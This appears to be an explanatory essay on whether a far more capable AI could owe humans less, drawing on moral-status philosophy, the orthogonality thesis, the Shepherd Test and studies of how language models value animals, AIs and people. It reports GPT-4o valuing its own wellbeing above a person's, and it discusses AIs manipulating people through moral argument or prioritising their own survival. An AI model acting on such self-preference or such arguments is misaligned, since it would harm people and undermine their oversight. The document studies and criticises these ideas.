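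Hobbes names three main causes of conflict: competition for the same things, distrust and the desire for glory. Distrust leads people to conquer their neighbours for safety, but only until nobody is left who could endanger them. An AI with an enormous advantage would have less reason to attack out of distrust, but competition would remain.

In the eighteenth century, David Hume considered an even more unequal relationship. He imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak to resist them or ever make them feel the effects of resentment. He thought people should treat these creatures gently, out of humanity, but wouldn't owe them justice. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac calls this passage controversial. *Hume on Resentment* points out that Hume describes the creatures' position in terms that seem social, such as obeying commands and giving up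 possessions. But he denies that they and people form a society, because a society requires some equality.

For Hume, justice is largely about property and promises. Suppose an AI wants a valley where a thousand people live. If it owes them justice, it has to buy the valley or leave it alone. If it owes them only gentle treatment, it may take the valley without asking, as long as it moves them somewhere comfortable. People would be in the position of the weak creatures Hume describes, who are owed gentle treatment but not justice, once they could neither damage the AI nor withhold anything it needed.

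David Gauthier used bargaining theory to give this tradition a modern form in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that moral rules are limits that self-interested people would accept because they all do better when everyone follows them. He also thought that bargaining must start from a fair position, in which nobody has gained by leaving someone else worse off than they would have been without the interaction. This is close to Mohseni's no-interaction baseline. It would rule out taking a villager's pasture and then offering him a job on worse terms.

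But in Gauthier's theory an agent accepts such limits because it expects to gain from cooperating. An AI that could produce everything it wanted without people, and had nothing to fear from them, would have no reason to accept them. Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage.

### Who gets left out

Critics object that theories basing morality on mutual advantage fail to protect those who most need it. A newborn baby can't help or hurt anyone, and people born in 200 years can't punish anyone alive today for polluting their water. Mutual advantage is a good explanation of why countries keep trade agreements, but a poor one of why torturing a baby is wrong, because it would be wrong even if the baby had no family and nobody ever found out.

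The stronger side also tends to decide who is too weak to be owed justice. Hume himself wrote that their superiority over Native Americans had tempted Europeans to see themselves in this position, and to abandon justice and even humanity.

Defenders of mutual advantage can justify protecting many vulnerable people indirectly. Parents care about their babies and will insist on rules that keep them safe. Anyone might become disabled in an accident, so even a selfish person has a reason to support help for disabled people, just as they have a reason to buy insurance. These arguments give an AI little reason to protect people. It can't become human, so it doesn't need the insurance. People would be safe only if another agent with leverage over the AI cared about them, as a dog is safer when its owner might sue anyone who hurts it.

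### Being able to suffer and being able to reason

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that the interests of any being that can suffer or enjoy things count, and that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. On this view, the same amount of pain is equally bad in a professor, a baby and a pig. A human may still have more to lose than a pig by dying, for example because she has plans for the next forty years.

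In this view, intelligence doesn't give a being moral status. An AI that could prove any theorem but felt nothing would have none, and it would be wrong to hurt even a mouse for the AI's sake. If the AI could feel pain, that pain would matter as much as the same pain in anyone else.

Allen Buchanan puts more weight on reason. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (Agar, 2012) explains his view that a person is a being that can act on reasons, hold others to account and be held to account. On this view, animals matter too, but persons have a higher status, and all of them have it equally. Becoming better at reasoning doesn't raise a person's status, just as citizens in many countries can vote at 18 but don't get extra votes at 60.

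Under Buchanan's threshold, people have a claim against manipulation as well as violence. If someone can understand and respond to reasons, a stronger agent should offer them reasons instead of exploiting their weaknesses. This is true however much better the stronger agent is at reasoning.

Shelly Kagan thinks moral status comes in degrees. According to Lloyd, he holds that a harm to a human is morally worse than an equally severe harm to a dog or a cow. To illustrate, suppose we multiply the severity of a harm by the victim's status, which is 1 for a human and 0.2 for a dog. Ten units of pain then count as 10 in the human and 2 in the dog.

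Lloyd argues that our intuitions support this view less than they first seem to. Many familiar comparisons are poor tests of it. For example, someone who rescues a human before a dog may simply think the human has more to lose, and Singer could agree without giving the human a higher moral status.

### A being as far above humans as humans are above dogs

Philosophers developed these theories when humans were the most capable beings anyone knew of. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) imagines "supra-persons", whose mental abilities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the most capable animals. He is writing about genetically enhanced humans, but much of the argument would also apply to an AI with the same abilities if it had a mind in the relevant sense.

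McMahan begins with the claim that most people think it would be permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save one human, but not to kill one innocent human to save another. Yet most don't think killing an innocent person is always wrong, however high the stakes. Suppose it is permissible only if nothing else would stop about 1,000 other innocent people from being murdered. Then the difference between people and chimpanzees is one of degree, because it takes much more to justify killing a person.

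Sacrificing supra-persons might be even harder to justify. McMahan finds it plausible enough that killing one ordinary person could be permissible to save 900 or 950 supra-persons, and that it might take 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary lives to justify killing one supra-person. In these examples, ordinary people would still have far more protection than chimpanzees have now, so a higher status for others needn't reduce humans to the status of animals.

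Buchanan doubts that a higher moral status is possible. People already differ greatly in how well they reason, and we don't think a brilliant lawyer has a stronger right to life than her least able client, so it is unclear why a larger difference of the same kind would matter. McMahan suspects Buchanan is right, but thinks enhanced beings might also have abilities of a new kind. They might directly experience what someone else is feeling while thinking about it from their own point of view, which could be a better basis for moral decisions than empathy.

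Agar argues that even a difference in degree could matter if it were large enough. He compares personhood to the intermediate class at a language school. Students in the class vary a good deal, and a small improvement doesn't move a student to the advanced class, but a large enough one does. Every human might be in the intermediate class for reasoning, with room for something else above them.

Buchanan also objects that nobody can say what the higher standard would be. Agar replies that we should expect this, because if we fully understood the reasoning that defined the higher status, we could do it ourselves and would already have that status. Similarly, someone who understands the proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce its main steps.

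Agar's positive argument extrapolates from three cases: rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more. Reasoning can presumably keep improving without limit, so he thinks there is probably at least one level above persons. But three cases are few to extrapolate from, and humans made the ranking that puts humans at the top.

A better argument is that accountability also comes in degrees. A trained dog is slightly accountable, since its owner can expect it not to bite guests. If dogs rank below people because they are much less accountable, an agent that almost never made moral mistakes might rank people below itself for the same reason. Buchanan's defenders can answer that people can discuss whether a rule is fair, which no dog can do. The critic would then need to name something equally important that the agent can do and people can't do at all.

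*How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* (Terrill, 2021) argues that anyone who believes in a threshold for full moral status must rank radically enhanced beings above ordinary people. On this view, if full status is the highest there is, those beings will have it, and people will drop to the partial status that animals have now. This seems to assume its conclusion. Terrill defines "post-persons" as having a higher status, and the argument treats human abilities as rudimentary once better ones exist. But people don't lose the ability to follow an argument when a cleverer being arrives, so they would still meet a threshold based on that ability.

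### Could such a being justify sacrificing people?

Suppose the AI has feelings and wants to harm one person for its own benefit. The theories lead to quite different verdicts.

| Basis of what is owed | Standing of the far more capable AI | Could it justify sacrificing a person for its own benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Rough equality of power | Depends on leverage | It would do no injustice, though Hume would still ask for gentle treatment |
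| Sentience, with total welfare as the goal | Equal consideration | Yes, if it gained more than the person lost |
| One threshold for personhood | Same as a person's | No, except perhaps to prevent a catastrophe |
| Graded status, with total weighted welfare as the goal | Higher, if status keeps rising with ability | Yes, and a smaller gain would be enough |
| A second threshold above personhood | Higher | Perhaps often, as with laboratory animals today |

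Equal consideration doesn't guarantee that humans are protected. Suppose something would give the AI 1,000 units of happiness but make a person lose 100. A utilitarian such as Singer, who wants the most total happiness, would have to favour the AI. The philosopher Robert Nozick called a creature with such a large capacity for enjoyment a "utility monster". If we also multiply gains and losses by moral status, and the AI's status is 5 while a human's is 1, any gain to the AI above 20 units outweighs the person's loss of 100.

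Agar worries about what happens when sacrifice can bring benefits as well as prevent disasters. People might accept sending a few power plant workers to their deaths to stop a reactor from destroying a town. They don't accept lethal medical experiments on a few people, even if the results would help millions, but they do accept such experiments on monkeys.

It may be wrong to use people for others' benefit because people can reason, and the arrival of a superior being wouldn't change that. Or it may be wrong only because nobody involved has a higher status, in which case people would lose their protection when such a being arrived. Agar thinks the pattern so far favours the second explanation. People feed carrots to rabbits and test medicines on monkeys, so a being of higher status might be entitled to test its medicines on people. It might also find uses for human brains and bodies that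 nobody has thought of.

In Agar's scenario, these beings take only what morality allows, so people's only legitimate complaint is against whoever created them. He concludes that nobody should risk creating them, because they would be extremely needy in moral terms and we have no duty to bring such needs into existence.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that beings of higher status are possible but rejects this conclusion. Agar's evidence comes from how people treat animals, which is often badly. For example, Agar notes that a monkey used in Parkinson's research wouldn't get the resulting treatment until every human patient had received it. That may be an injustice to the monkey rather than a sign of what its status permits. Beings who always acted well might have to compensate the people they harmed, and might leave them no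 worse off overall.

Douglas also thinks the harm could be worth it even without compensation. He imagines a world with all the animals that exist today but no persons, and an observer who can add persons to it. They would make life worse for the animals but would often have rich and fulfilling lives. It isn't obvious that adding them would be wrong, although by the same reasoning humans could be justified in creating beings that made human life worse. This defence works for an AI only if its life is good for the AI, which it wouldn't be if the AI felt nothing.

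People would also need to decide whether to trust the AI's own opinion about moral status. Agar thinks we should defer to sincere beings with much better minds on such questions, as a weak mathematics student accepts that 0.999… equals 1. But the student can check with many mathematicians, who gain nothing if she believes them. An AI that claimed to outrank people might gain a great deal if they believed it, and they might be unable to tell a moral discovery from manipulation. They would be safer with a fixed rule never to give up their basic rights because of an AI's argument, much like a rule never to share a password.

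### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Suppose somebody proved that strong agents must never harm weak ones for their own gain. An AI could understand the proof and still harm people if it had no desire to be good. This possibility follows from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

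A typical chess program looks ahead, scores the positions it could reach and picks the move that leads to the best score. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will search just as deeply and effectively for ways to lose.

Other philosophers think that reasoning well can change what an agent wants. Singer compares reason to an escalator, because someone who steps onto it may end up going further than she intended. Suppose she objects to being robbed because it hurts her. Robbery hurts other people too, so if she thinks only her own pain matters, she needs to say what is special about it. "It's mine" is a weak answer, since everyone else can say the same. Arguments like this have helped persuade people to care about slaves, foreigners and animals. An agent that reasons much better than people do might see their force more clearly.

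Human behaviour offers only mixed support for this. In a 2014 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other professors on matters such as voting, giving to charity and eating meat. The ethicists held stricter views on some of these but didn't behave clearly better on any of them. Singer's side can reply that professors get hungry and have weak wills, and that an AI might be better at doing what it thought was right.

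The chess program is also an easy case for Bostrom because it can't ask whether winning is worthwhile. An AI that could think about anything could ask this about its own goal, but it would need some standard to answer by. An AI that wanted only paperclips would judge the goal by whether having it led to more paperclips. People don't seem to work like this. Someone can lose their faith or have a child and come to want very different things, without having judged the change by one fixed standard. If an AI's values were as loosely organised as a person's, thinking might change them too, though not necessarily for the better.

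Bostrom argues that even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, an AI could be superb at planning while lacking some other ability that full understanding requires. Philosophers might not call such an AI perfectly rational, but it could still outmanoeuvre humans. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on intelligence alone to make AI safe, because planning ability is enough to make an AI dangerous.

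The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones developers will produce. Training might give most AIs some concern for people, and even a little might be enough if Christiano is right that sparing people would take few resources.

An AI with excellent morals might not be safe either. The superior beings Agar imagines behave perfectly and still experiment on people, and an AI that wanted as much happiness as possible might replace people with happier creatures. Hoping that a more intelligent AI will be kinder to humans therefore means hoping both that it will care about morality and that the correct morality protects humans.

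### The Shepherd Test

Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, suggest judging an advanced AI by how it treats less capable agents. They call their proposal the Shepherd Test, after a shepherd who looks after a flock, protects it from predators and sometimes kills some of the sheep. It has four dimensions, modelled on how people treat animals:

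- **Care:** the AI protects, teaches or otherwise helps a weaker agent.
- **Control:** it steers the weaker agent toward its own goals, while aware that it is the more powerful of the two.
- **Instrumental use:** it uses the weaker agent for its own long-term benefit, even if this costs the weaker agent its freedom or existence.
- **Ethical justification:** it can give a moral reason for what it does.

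The mathematical version replaces ethical justification with the priority the AI gives to its own survival. It scores the AI from 0 to 1 on this and on instrumental use, control and care. To pass, the AI has to reach a threshold on every score. The thresholds for use, control and survival are well above 0.5, while the one for care lies between two limits that Bouneffouf and colleagues don't specify.

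With some invented numbers, the test works like this.

| | Use | Control | Care | Survival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | |
| AI that farms weaker agents | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Pass |
| AI that only helps them | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | Fail |

An AI that never exploited weaker agents would therefore fail, however kind it was. This is partly deliberate. Bouneffouf and colleagues write that an AI that merely cooperates doesn't meet the threshold, because it hasn't had to manage the kind of conflict people face when they love their pets and eat other animals. But they also write that an AI that passed would recognise the risks of "domesticating" humans and actively avoid doing so. Such an AI seems unlikely to score highly for control and instrumental use.

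The test makes more sense as a warning sign than as a mark of good character. Bouneffouf and colleagues describe the ability to manipulate, nurture and use weaker agents as a potentially dangerous threshold. An AI that reached it could treat people the way people treat livestock. On that reading, their suggestion that regulators might certify agents as "Shepherd-compliant" is odd, because a certificate based on these thresholds would reward exploitation.

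The Shepherd Test is a conceptual proposal, with no experiments and no agreed way to calculate the scores. Bouneffouf and colleagues sketch one possible version, in which a capable household robot shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a faulty toy robot and a simulated pet that needs charging. The main robot earns rewards only for how well the household runs. Researchers could watch whether the main robot frees the cleaning robot when it gets stuck, uses the toy to block sunlight, or keeps the pet away from its charger.

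But if none of the three machines can feel anything, neglecting them isn't cruel, and a robot that knew this might treat a real dog quite differently. Asking the robot to justify itself may not help either, because an AI that writes well could produce a respectable moral argument for almost anything it did.

### How current models rank weaker beings

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested how 17 language models judge the treatment of animals. The models were given 1,003 short statements that took some use of animals for granted, such as praise for a pigskin jacket or a day's pheasant shooting. They had to decide whether each statement was speciesist, meaning that it discriminated against a being because of its species, and whether it was morally wrong. On average, they called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong.

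Many people see nothing wrong with leather, so the second figure isn't an error rate. It does show that a model can recognise a kind of discrimination without objecting to it. The models also seemed to have absorbed Western customs, as they condemned 49% of the statements about fur but only 28% of those about meat.

More capable models weren't consistently more concerned about animals. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 condemned the statements about 8 percentage points more often than its ordinary model V3, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini came second to last. Claude Sonnet 3.5 condemned 30% of the statements, Sonnet 3.7 condemned 19%, and Sonnet 4 condemned 21%. We might expect a clearer trend if better reasoning reliably led to wider moral concern, though these models also differ in their training.

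In another experiment, Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models went along with the sentence 59% of the time on average for pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. Intelligence can't explain this difference, since pigs are not obviously less intelligent than cats. A being's protection may depend instead on whether the people who wrote the training text were fond of it.

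The researchers also gave seven models moral dilemmas that psychologists had given to people. In one set, two boats are sinking and there is time to save only one. The models nearly always saved one human rather than several dogs or pigs, even when the other boat held 100 animals. American adults favoured humans less strongly, and children aged five to nine much less strongly.

This could mean that the models care about species, or that they assume humans have greater mental abilities or longer lives ahead of them. Another set of dilemmas separated species from mental ability. In these, a human and a chimpanzee are dying, and there is only enough medicine for one. The descriptions specify each one's mental ability and state that both can suffer equally.

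| Who is more capable | People's choice | Models' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The human | No preference, in all seven models |
| The chimpanzee | The human | The chimpanzee in five models, no preference in two |
| The human | The human | The human in six models, no preference in one |

When both patients belonged to the same species, nearly all the models also favoured the more capable one, while people favoured it only slightly. This suggests that the models give more weight to ability than people do, and less to species.

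A rule that favours the more capable patient would put a far more capable AI ahead of a human, just as it puts a human ahead of a dog. Jotautaitė and colleagues didn't include AIs among the patients, so they didn't test whether models would apply the rule this way. The models may have relied on ability because the descriptions drew attention to it, and they might have relied on height or hair colour if the descriptions had emphasised those instead. The surveys were probably in the models' training data, so some answers may reflect what the models had learned about the right way to respond.

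*Utility Engineering* (2025) compared how much language models value AIs and people. The researchers asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then calculated what value each outcome must have to explain the choices. They concluded that language models have coherent value systems that emerge from training. The same method gives exchange rates between lives. If a model is equally likely to choose saving one person from group A or ten from group B, it values each person in group A ten times as much as each person in group B. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

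This result is more worrying than a preference for clever chimpanzees, but it comes from hypothetical choices in which GPT-4o had to choose one side. If a model has no real view, a slight leaning toward one answer can look like a ranking of lives. In the medicine dilemmas, models could say that saving either patient was equally right, and all seven did so when the human and the chimpanzee were equally capable.
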